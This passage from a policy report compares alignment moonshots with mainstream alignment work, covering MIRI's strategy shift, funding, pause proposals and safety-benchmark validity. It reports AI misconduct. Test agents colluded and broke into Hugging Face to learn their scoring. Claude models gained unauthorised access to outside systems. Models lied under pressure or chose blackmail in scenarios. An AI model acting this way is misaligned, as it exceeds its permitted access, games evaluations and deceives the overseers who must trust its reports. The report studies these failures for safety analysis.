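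Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed, arguing that it was better placed to do research than public campaigning. Thiergart wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. Thiergart's own technical knowledge carried over to policy when Thiergart and Peter Barnett became the first members of a new technical AI governance team, which MIRI planned to expand to between five and eight people.

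The theorists on the agent foundations team instead left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as a separate group with its own funds, but decided to part ways. In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* having been out of work for over a month without securing a grant. Demski had been looking for both jobs and grants, but went back to research and asked readers for donations. Arb Research lists new theoretical work in 2025 by Demski and two other former MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat.

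So closing the team does not appear to have freed many researchers for mainstream alignment work. Three people are a tiny sample, and a review of published research would miss any theorist who took a job in policy or left the field. But these three kept working on theory after their employer gave up on it, which suggests that they either strongly preferred it or had few good alternatives.

The money moved much more easily. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025), though by then it was doing only a little technical alignment research. MIRI had not known whether donors to its alignment research would also pay for campaigning. Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of the $6 million target, but early in 2026 one donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing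 major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

MIRI's best-known researchers moved too. Yudkowsky and Soares joined the communications team, which had about seven people at the end of 2025, and wrote a bestselling book about the danger of superintelligence. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. A reader of MIRI's announcement had wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge would be good at communications, and these two evidently were. If they had stayed with theory after 2023, they could have given up a great deal of influence. Ten years earlier they would probably have given up much less, because few politicians were ready to listen.

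### People and money from outside the field

Moonshots can bring new resources to AI safety as well as divide existing ones. ARIA funds many kinds of ambitious research, so without Safeguarded AI, the money would more likely have gone to another ARIA programme than to testing language models. The programme has also invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society could govern safeguarded AI systems. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that their report will attract new people to brain emulation. If they are physicists and microscopists, mainstream alignment work would lose very little.

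Bringing outsiders into AI safety is useful only if their work helps make AI safer, and a logician who accepts an ARIA grant and carries on exactly as before may not do that. But an organisation with an unusual research programme can pass people on to others. While MIRI still did mostly technical work, it often advised researchers and engineers who did not suit its own projects to apply to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Some people who first approached MIRI may therefore have ended up in mainstream work, though nobody seems to have counted them.

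Policy work also attracts new money, so bringing in outside donors is not an advantage unique to moonshots. Of the 350 donors to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, 195 had never given before, and they provided 38 per cent of the total. The $10 million from Moskovitz is less likely to be new to the field, because he already funds much of AI safety through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

### How large can the cost be?

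The table's highest estimate for AI moonshots is 123 people. If all of them would otherwise have been typical mainstream researchers, which is an extreme assumption, mainstream work would lose 123 researchers. Technical staff at AI safety organisations grew by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025, which at the 2025 level means about 130 more people each year. The rough maximum loss is therefore about one year's growth.

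With the proportions from the invented example, the cost falls to

123 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 22

or about 2 per cent of the 1,100 people working on AI safety and policy. Brain emulation adds little unless many neuroscientists would otherwise have chosen AI safety. If 5 per cent of 500 would have, again at 60 per cent of typical output, the cost rises by 15, to about 3 per cent in all. If there are only 15 people in AI moonshots, the loss would be hard to notice.

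Other work could lose more talent than estimated if moonshots take a few senior people. Someone who can run a research group or persuade a legislator may be worth many junior researchers, but a tally of full-time equivalents counts them equally. The estimate also applies only to moonshots at their present size. A multibillion-dollar project to scan a human brain would compete for far more engineers and donors.

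For now, moving people out of moonshots would shrink the moonshots more than it would enlarge any other work. If Arb Research's lowest estimate is right, losing ten people would end the guaranteed safe AI programme, and those ten would add less than 2 per cent to the number of people who train AI models to behave well.

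## Is neglecting long shots a failure of its own?

If ten researchers might find what everyone else has missed, defenders of moonshots argue, refusing to pay them can be as serious a mistake as wasting their time. The argument is familiar in philanthropy. In "Hits-based Giving" (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, would fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Suppose one $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and another has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The second prevents an average of

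0.1 × 5,000 = 500

deaths, so Karnofsky considers the two equally good. If the second could prevent 6,000 deaths, a funder who insisted on certainty would be choosing the worse grant.

Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. One success like these could make up for many failures, but nobody knows how many failures there were. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 towards a study to find out.

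Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become a little more cautious. According to its *Hits-Based Giving*, staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose safer grants. The organization still defends long shots. It began funding David Baker's laboratory in 2017, when few others would pay for its plan to design proteins with machine learning, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

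A failed grant can also do harm. *Hits- or misses-based giving* points out that a failed start-up costs only its investors' money, and gives the hypothetical example of a biosecurity programme that produces a $5 protective suit which doesn't work against anthrax. Anyone who trusted the suit would be in more danger than someone who had no suit and stayed away. Karnofsky allows for this by asking funders to consider how much harm a project could do as well as how much good.

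### Bednets and vaccines

Ngo's remark that bednets may have distracted donors from malaria vaccines and gene drives applies the same reasoning to a real choice. (A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads unusually fast through a population, in this case of mosquitoes.) Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he made the remark, took malaria to kill about 500,000 people a year and bednets to prevent a death for about $5,000. Ending malaria a year sooner would then be worth as much as

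500,000 × $5,000 = $2.5 billion

spent on bednets. He thought that $250 million, or perhaps even $25 million, could plausibly bring vaccines into use a year earlier. One vaccine had been in clinical trials since 1997, and Ngo blamed a 2015 decision by the World Health Organization for delaying it by almost a decade.

His calculation assumes a vaccine would end malaria, but existing vaccines give only partial protection. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that donors had not ignored malaria research, which received over $7 billion between 2007 and 2018. They added that many experts in the 1960s had wrongly expected a vaccine within a few decades. People still dispute whether vaccines or bednets are more cost-effective. In a discussion of *Malaria vaccines*, the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, who admitted to being biased, argued that most of the gap disappears after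 adjusting for age. Only 15 to 20 per cent of bednets cover children under five, the group that gets the vaccine.

Ngo's best evidence is about a vaccine that already existed but still needed approval and money. That is a good reason to look for cheap ways to speed up ambitious solutions, but a weaker reason to fund something with a 1 per cent chance of working. Gene drives are a better example of a long shot. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $17.5 million to a group developing them, and it reports that its funding has advanced the science but not yet saved any lives.

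### Methods that fail together

A funder might reasonably support a long shot even if mainstream work is the better bet taken alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why with ten safety techniques that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail in the same circumstances, it is still 10 per cent, and nine of them add nothing.

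Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques on seven possible causes of failure, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three techniques that need few resources have almost all the same weaknesses. They train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI or answers from a weaker supervisor. Two techniques that need more resources have fewer weaknesses in common with these three. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses, even if it is more likely to fail when used alone.

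AE Studio, a software company that researches neglected approaches to alignment, makes a similar case for taking "many shots on goal". It once illustrated this with 100 neglected approaches, each with a 1 per cent chance of being crucial. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. But suppose the 100 approaches are really ten families of ten, and every member of a family succeeds or fails together. The figure is then only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Even an approach that could be crucial helps only if somebody makes it work in time. AE Studio also has an interest in the conclusion, since it invites funders to support this research.

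*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, accepts making many bets but argues for limiting the harm each could do. Its example is training AI on signals read directly from people's brains, which might teach the AI to manipulate those signals. Ten risky bets may be worse than one, because any of them could cause harm.

### An invented example

Suppose that *n* mainstream researchers have a chance of solving alignment of

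0.4 × (1 − exp(−*n*/30))

The first few researchers greatly raise the chance that mainstream methods succeed, and later ones raise it less, because the most promising work gets done first. The chance never exceeds 40 per cent, however many researchers there are, because in the other 60 per cent of cases mainstream methods share a flaw that extra staff would not fix.

With 100 researchers, the chance of success is 38.57 per cent. If ten of them move to a moonshot, it falls to 38.01 per cent, a loss of 0.56 percentage points. Suppose the moonshot has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding when the mainstream fails. It then adds

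(1 − 0.3801) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0062

or 0.62 points, so the net gain is about 0.06 points. The moonshot is just worth having, although each of its researchers is far less likely to be part of a success.

Now suppose that publicity about the moonshot makes a useful law 1 percentage point less likely, and that the law would have raised the chance of avoiding disaster by 10 points. The cost is 0.1 points, enough to turn the small gain into a small loss. Other changes matter much more:

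| Change to the example | Loss to mainstream work (points) | Gain from the moonshot (points) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.62 | +0.06 |
| The moonshot weakens policy, costing 0.1 points | 0.56 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| The moonshot has a 0.5% chance when the mainstream fails | 0.56 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| The field has 50 researchers at the start | 2.99 | 0.71 | −2.28 |
| The field has 200 researchers at the start | 0.02 | 0.60 | +0.58 |
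| Only 3 of the 10 would otherwise do mainstream work | 0.15 | 0.62 | +0.47 |

A moonshot is worth supporting, even if it does slight political damage, if mainstream alignment work is crowded or the mathematicians involved would otherwise go back to mathematics. But if the mainstream is badly short of people, the moonshot is a mistake even without political damage. The field has roughly 600 technical researchers, but that number doesn't settle whether it is crowded or short-staffed, because nobody knows how quickly the value of an extra researcher falls as the field grows.

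### Promises can outgrow budgets

Defenders of moonshots sometimes say that they take up too small a share of the field to do much harm. That is a good answer to the complaint that moonshots draw talent from other work, but a moonshot's promise can reach just as many politicians however few people work on it.

In the example, cutting the moonshot from ten researchers to five might halve its chance of success to 0.5 per cent. The loss to mainstream work would fall to 0.26 points and the gain to 0.31. But if the political damage comes from what people say about the moonshot, it might stay at 0.1 points. The net effect would then be a loss of about 0.05 points, slightly worse than with ten researchers.

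Critics would still need evidence that moonshots do political damage, and none has so far emerged from the disputes over AI policy. But an effect of 0.1 points would be far too small to detect, and even the careful American experiment on solar geoengineering could have missed a much larger one. Both sides are therefore relying on judgement about an effect that might decide the matter.

Karnofsky suggests a more practical remedy, which is for people who back long shots to be open about their doubts. He thinks this openness is part of what separates them from the arrogant, and he finds it arrogant to imply that other people's work is unimportant. By that standard, Dalrymple did well when he listed the likely obstacles to his uploading plan, but Tegmark and Omohundro did badly when they called provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. Giving honest odds takes almost no effort and would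 leave politicians with less reason to relax.

### Would moonshots fail for different reasons?

The 1 per cent in the example is the moonshot's chance of success *when mainstream work fails*. This can be much lower than its overall chance. Suppose a moonshot succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but mainstream work also succeeds in four-fifths of those cases. The moonshot then adds only 0.2 points, much less than the 0.56 points it takes away.

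Fast progress in AI is one reason to expect such an overlap. If mainstream researchers fail because AI improves too quickly for them, brain emulation will almost certainly come too late as well. Provable safety could also fail along with the mainstream because deceptive AI assistants might corrupt the world models they help to write.

Moonshots have a better claim to independence if the mainstream fails because its methods are unsound, not because it runs out of time. An emulated brain would not get its motives from the training used on today's models, so a flaw in that training need not affect it. The search for a mathematical theory of agents might also explain why the training had failed. But an unusual approach is not necessarily independent, so independence has to be shown for each moonshot and each way the mainstream might fail.

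Dung and Mai don't provide that evidence, because none of the programmes discussed here is among their seven techniques. They also call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves some points unresolved. For instance, their table lists iterated amplification, one of the expensive techniques, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They do note that companies might refuse to use a provably safe system if it performed worse than its rivals. Cheap mainstream techniques avoid that problem, so the weaknesses do differ in this respect.

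They also found that two techniques together avoid almost all the failures on their list. One trains AI systems to expose each other's errors in debates, and the other alters a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. If the two can be combined, a funder who wants variety could try this less expensive option before paying for a brain scanner.

### Time, and something to wait for

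A pause would change the comparison by giving slow programmes more time. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) lists a global pause, whole brain emulation and a new ability to verify AI systems formally among the possible milestones on the way to safe AI. He observes, much as the 2026 memo did, that emulation might take so long that a pause "could well be necessary".

MIRI's 2024 strategy combined a pause with a moonshot. Its leading hope was that countries would together prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop uploading, more intelligent people or something similar. In an exchange about MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky doubted that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. In his view, academic institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research, so people would need to become more intelligent first. If he is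 right, a pause spent only on today's research would fail, and the main reason to pause would be to pursue a moonshot.

Which long shots a pause could help depends on its length. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. That delay could give researchers more than a decade to work on provable safety, but it would probably end several years too soon for emulation, which is unlikely before the mid-2040s according to the memo.

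A pause also needs some way to end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as human extinction. A moonshot could help meet that condition. In his essay on restraining AI, Carlsmith argues that governments are less likely to adopt a halt if it lacks a serious plan for approving AI systems later.

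He also points out that other disasters could happen during a halt. He uses a figure of 0.1 per cent a year for existential risks other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, which adds up to about 2 percentage points over 20 years. If emulation had a 10 per cent chance of being ready by then and would reduce the risk from AI by 30 points, the expected benefit would be 3 points, enough to justify the wait. But nearly all of that benefit would come at the end, so for most of the 20 years the halt would seem to be achieving nothing. Steady mainstream progress would make the halt easier to defend.

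Before any pause exists, the two efforts can compete. Carlsmith warns that too much attention to provable safety could leave too little for duller but more tractable work. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai worried that if MIRI's case for a pause relied on alignment being hard, a few years of apparent progress could undermine it, whether or not the progress was real. A breakthrough announced by a moonshot could undermine the case as easily as one announced by an AI company. Dai proposed giving politicians other reasons for a pause as well.

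Ngo worries that campaigners for a pause will turn against useful research, as some environmentalists oppose carbon capture because they fear it will make people feel better without solving the real problem. A campaign that treated all hopeful technical research as a threat would lose the support of the people who could make use of a pause.

MIRI expects a long moratorium to exempt narrow AI that helps with biology and medicine (*Summary*, 2026). That exemption would suit brain research well, but provable safety needs more capable AI and might require a separate exemption.

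Moonshots and a pause therefore help each other most once a pause has begun. Until then, advocates have to tell politicians in the same speech that the research is promising enough to wait for but too uncertain to rely on. MIRI's choice suggests that the pause should come first. Its leaders hoped for uploading, but they put the institute's effort into gaining the time needed to develop it.

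## Is mainstream alignment work the greater false reassurance?

Some defenders of moonshots think mainstream alignment work is the more dangerous comfort. They argue that the methods that make today's models behave well may fail on far more capable ones, yet companies and governments rely on them. The results of mainstream work are also much more visible to the public. Few people outside AI safety have heard of provable safety, but anyone who uses a chatbot has seen that it is polite, usually follows instructions, and refuses to explain how to make a poison.

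Companies do cite mainstream alignment work as a reason to carry on. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Nobody in the disputes over a pause cited a moonshot as a reason to carry on. Some safeguards only limit who can use a model, which is not alignment work, and Amodei called for a slowdown a month later anyway. Still, Anthropic's August statement is the clearest case so far of a company using its safety work to argue that it need not stop.

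### Plans that miss the hard part

Soares made the counter-charge in detail in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people were clever enough they invented birth control. He expects something similar to happen with AI:

1. At some point an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the tasks in its training.
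2. Many of its later gains come from its own thinking rather than from training, much as people now get most of their knowledge from culture rather than from their genes.
3. The world corrects an AI's false beliefs, because plans based on them fail. Hardly anything corrects a goal that differs from what its developers wanted.
4. Good behaviour that training had produced may therefore break down just as the AI becomes dangerous.

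Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", and he asks what each research plan would do about it. One plan was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep an AI truthful through the turn, any more than they know how to keep it pursuing some other goal. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expects the first AI to develop concepts that the second can't interpret. If the second improves fast enough to keep up, it will need to be aligned too. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which would pursue goals in the wider world. Soares thinks the services would either be too weak to matter or include one capable enough to pose the same alignment problem.

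He is less critical of interpretability, which he wants more people to work on, though he thinks its researchers aim too low. He also praises John Wentworth's search for concepts that any capable mind would share. He doesn't expect it to succeed, but success would solve a large part of the problem. He would have some hope if there were a hundred fairly unrelated agendas like that. As things stood, he predicted "death by problem not assailed". In the essay, Rob Bensinger, who helped edit it, objected to calling work on image classifiers "alignment" because that could create a false sense of progress.

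Soares invented most of his opponents' lines and warned that he might have misrepresented them. His argument about the sharp left turn is also hard to test, though that doesn't make it wrong. He did not expect AI to provide much more warning than it already had by 2022, so a well-behaved model is no evidence against him.

### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made a broader case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, their argument is:

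1. Developers grow AI models rather than design them, and nobody understands the result well.
2. An AI trained this way ends up with goals that match its developers' intentions only in familiar circumstances. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive, and would win any conflict with them.
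4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. Methods developed on weaker AI would have to work on the first AI able to kill everyone.
5. No company has a plan good enough for that.

They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Few researchers dispute that developers understand their models poorly, but the claim about goals is more contested. One reply is Belrose's argument that training data is full of human values. Others who take the danger seriously think the book justifies fear but not near certainty, because goals can go somewhat wrong without being fatal.

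Supporters of mainstream work also reply that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. They need to align only the next model, which can then help with the one after. This makes each step easier but adds more of them. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the right goals, to invent a figure, the chance of getting through ten handovers would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60 per cent, unless people could detect a failed handover and repeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that, however small the steps, one of them leads from an AI that cannot take over to one that can.

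One can make the counter-charge without sharing their near certainty, because it requires only that good behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave. Many mainstream researchers accept that.

### What safety scores measure

Companies often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated whether those scores measure anything separate from general capability. The term means presenting work as progress on safety when it mostly tracks or advances general capability.

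The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' capability scores with their safety scores. A correlation of 100 per cent means that both scores rank the models in the same order, and −100 per cent means that the orders are opposite.

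| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Making similar decisions about people of different ages, races and genders | 33.2% |
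| Resisting human-written attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the maths scores on America's two main university entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The bigger model really would know more about ethics, but it would not necessarily act on that knowledge, and the bottom rows suggest that some dangers grow with capability.

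*Safetywashing* doesn't favour moonshots either. Ren, Basart and colleagues call alignment theory counterproductive, because intuitive arguments about which problems are separate from capability were often wrong.

Researchers have since built tests that separate the two better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally, then put them in situations that gave them a reason to lie. A model counted as lying if it contradicted its own neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 per cent) but less honest (−59.9 per cent).

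Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar but less stable pattern. Among 21 models from 2024–25, those with more knowledge were more inclined to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −44 per cent, but it shrank to −16 per cent when they expanded the group to 40 models. Three safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. A small Llama model scored best for not carrying out harmful tasks, but in another test it wrongly labelled 96 per cent of harmless records as unsafe. Its good score may partly reflect incompetence, because a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

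Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 test for risks that researchers have already defined and only two look for entirely unforeseen ones, and they warn that this emphasis risks "unwarranted confidence". About four-fifths of the benchmarks also rely mainly on pass or fail rates.

Even a perfect pass rate promises less than it seems to. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. A model that misbehaved 0.3 per cent of the time would have a chance of doing that of

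(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. So the tests can't comfortably rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

Regulators who want clear rules will need tests. One start-up founder told Axios that AI companies could try to game them (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

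### OpenAI's four-year plan

Mainstream researchers made the boldest promise of a future solution. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that existing alignment methods, which depend on people supervising AI, "will not scale to superintelligence". The team instead planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge amount of computing power. To make sure they could trust it, they would use AI to help judge work that people found hard to evaluate, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They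 would also deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their tests caught them.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and attention but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts easier. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job. If they are right about the odds of success, Superalignment was a moonshot by this report's definition, although OpenAI was optimistic about it.

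OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said that nobody had made clear whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. As with plastics recycling, breaking the promise had few consequences.

The plan to have AI do alignment research continued after the Superalignment team ended. Leike now leads alignment at Anthropic, where AI models already test other models for bad behaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline. Such a researcher could also help make AI more capable, and if it speeds up alignment and capabilities work equally,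 there will be no extra time for alignment.

OpenAI's pledge shows that mainstream researchers can overpromise as badly as anyone working on proofs, but not that any government relaxed because of it. OpenAI also said in the announcement that success was not guaranteed.

### Learning from real systems

Mainstream researchers have one great advantage over people working on moonshots, because they can try their methods on real models and see what goes wrong. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition helps them, because companies need better alignment tools to release better models. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second AI scores the results. Scores improved markedly during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google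 and OpenAI, but not for xAI's.

Rinehart quotes Leike as saying that researchers now have an alignment measure they can steadily improve. Such a measure is useful, but it also gives them a reason to raise the score by any means available. Competition mostly rewards companies for fixing faults that customers notice. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent references, but they can't tell whether it would behave well unsupervised.

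There has also been progress on some serious faults. Anthropic has reported far less misbehaviour in the blackmail tests its models once failed, though it also describes new failures, such as altering records, in the same line of research. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) suggests that honesty, resistance to manipulation and similar behaviours tend to go together in a model. If so, training one might improve the others, but no test on current models can show that this would hold for much stronger ones.

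Rinehart admits there is "no guarantee the trend will hold" as AI becomes much more capable. His argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, stopping would prevent people from gaining the knowledge they need to manage the danger. But people can only learn from mistakes they survive, so the argument depends on rejecting the book's claim that one mistake could be the last.

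Many mainstream researchers are open about these limits. Leike's own post is titled "Alignment is not solved", followed by the more hopeful claim that it increasingly looks solvable. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who described the available tools as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Statements like these are probably not meant to reassure the public.

### Alarm in 2026

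Three months after Rinehart's article, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), someone familiar with the matter says the break-in changed how AI companies thought about building more powerful models safely.

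Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, and unlikely in ordinary use. When its researchers edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, which weakens the explanation that it was only confused.

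In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further unintended actions, some on American government websites. Anthropic considered these much less severe and said they had done minimal harm. But according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had reported that such concerns got almost no attention from the White House or Congress.

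Staff are alarmed as well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so it is hard to tell how widespread the view is. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

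The evidence from mainstream work in 2026 has mostly alarmed people. It also gave them specific failures to cite when they asked for regulation, which a theory of agents or an unfinished brain scan could not have done. Soares had not expected much more warning of this kind. The incidents support his doubts about current methods but count against the idea that trouble would arrive with little notice.

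Alarm has had less effect on what companies and governments do. Trump refused a slowdown, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes companies that publicise the danger while preparing to sell shares. People who believe a warning may still act as though somebody else is dealing with the problem.

### Comparing the two kinds of reassurance

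| | Alignment moonshots | Mainstream alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Who might believe too much | Some funders and people who follow AI safety | Users, investors, regulators and company managers |
| Who gains from the belief | Researchers who need grants | Companies that sell AI and want to avoid restrictions |
| When an error would show | Often years later, since there is little to test | Within months for many faults in current models, but perhaps too late if the methods fail only on much stronger ones |

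Mainstream work has far greater reach, and the people who benefit from it have more money and influence. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. A company that uses a promise of safety to postpone regulation will probably use this one. If the promise is false, companies that believe it could also take more risk, as in Trammell's model, because they have AI models ready to deploy.

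Errors in mainstream alignment work are easier to find than errors in moonshots, though finding them can take time. Anthropic's first search for incidents, covering about 141,000 records, missed a case from January 2026 that staff discovered only in August. A later search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Seven months is a long time to miss a product failure recorded in the company's own files, but it is short compared with the wait for a brain emulation.

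That advantage applies to claims about models that already exist. A claim that the same methods will work on superintelligence is a promise about the future, and people may learn that it is wrong only when such a system exists. Mainstream work is therefore the greater false reassurance when people treat success with today's models as evidence that the larger problem is nearly solved. Regulators could guard against this by accepting a safety test as evidence only about the model that took it, and by demanding new evidence before a company trains or deploys a much stronger one.

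## Do people choose research agendas because they are comforting?

A company that cites its safety tests as a reason to keep building may sincerely trust them, but partly because stopping would be expensive. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. Critics suspect that people who work on moonshots do the same.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for support without noticing that the search is one-sided. A student who wants to believe in a brilliant academic future, for example, may remember more successes than failures. Kunda argues that people still need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they drop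 the conclusion if they can't make one. This constraint is weak in alignment, because nobody has a superintelligence to test methods on and a clever person can make a respectable case for most agendas.

Later research supports the basic idea. The NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* describes a preregistered 2025 study in which 504 people in Britain rated news messages and showed motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* mentions research in which even expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they wanted its conclusion to be true. A related theory holds that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their actions and beliefs conflict, but the largest attempt to repeat a standard experiment on it failed. *When replication fails*, by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues,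 discusses whether the experiment gave participants enough sense of having a choice.

It is much harder to show that a particular person's reasoning is motivated. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually already believe what they want to be true. Suppose a mathematician who favours safety proofs is unimpressed by a promising experiment on language models. Her hopes may have biased her, or she may have good reasons to expect such experiments to mislead. In one study the paper describes, people reported their beliefs and wishes separately before judging some research, and both affected their judgement. Psychologists also disagree about how much extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence is reasonable.

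### Accusations in every direction

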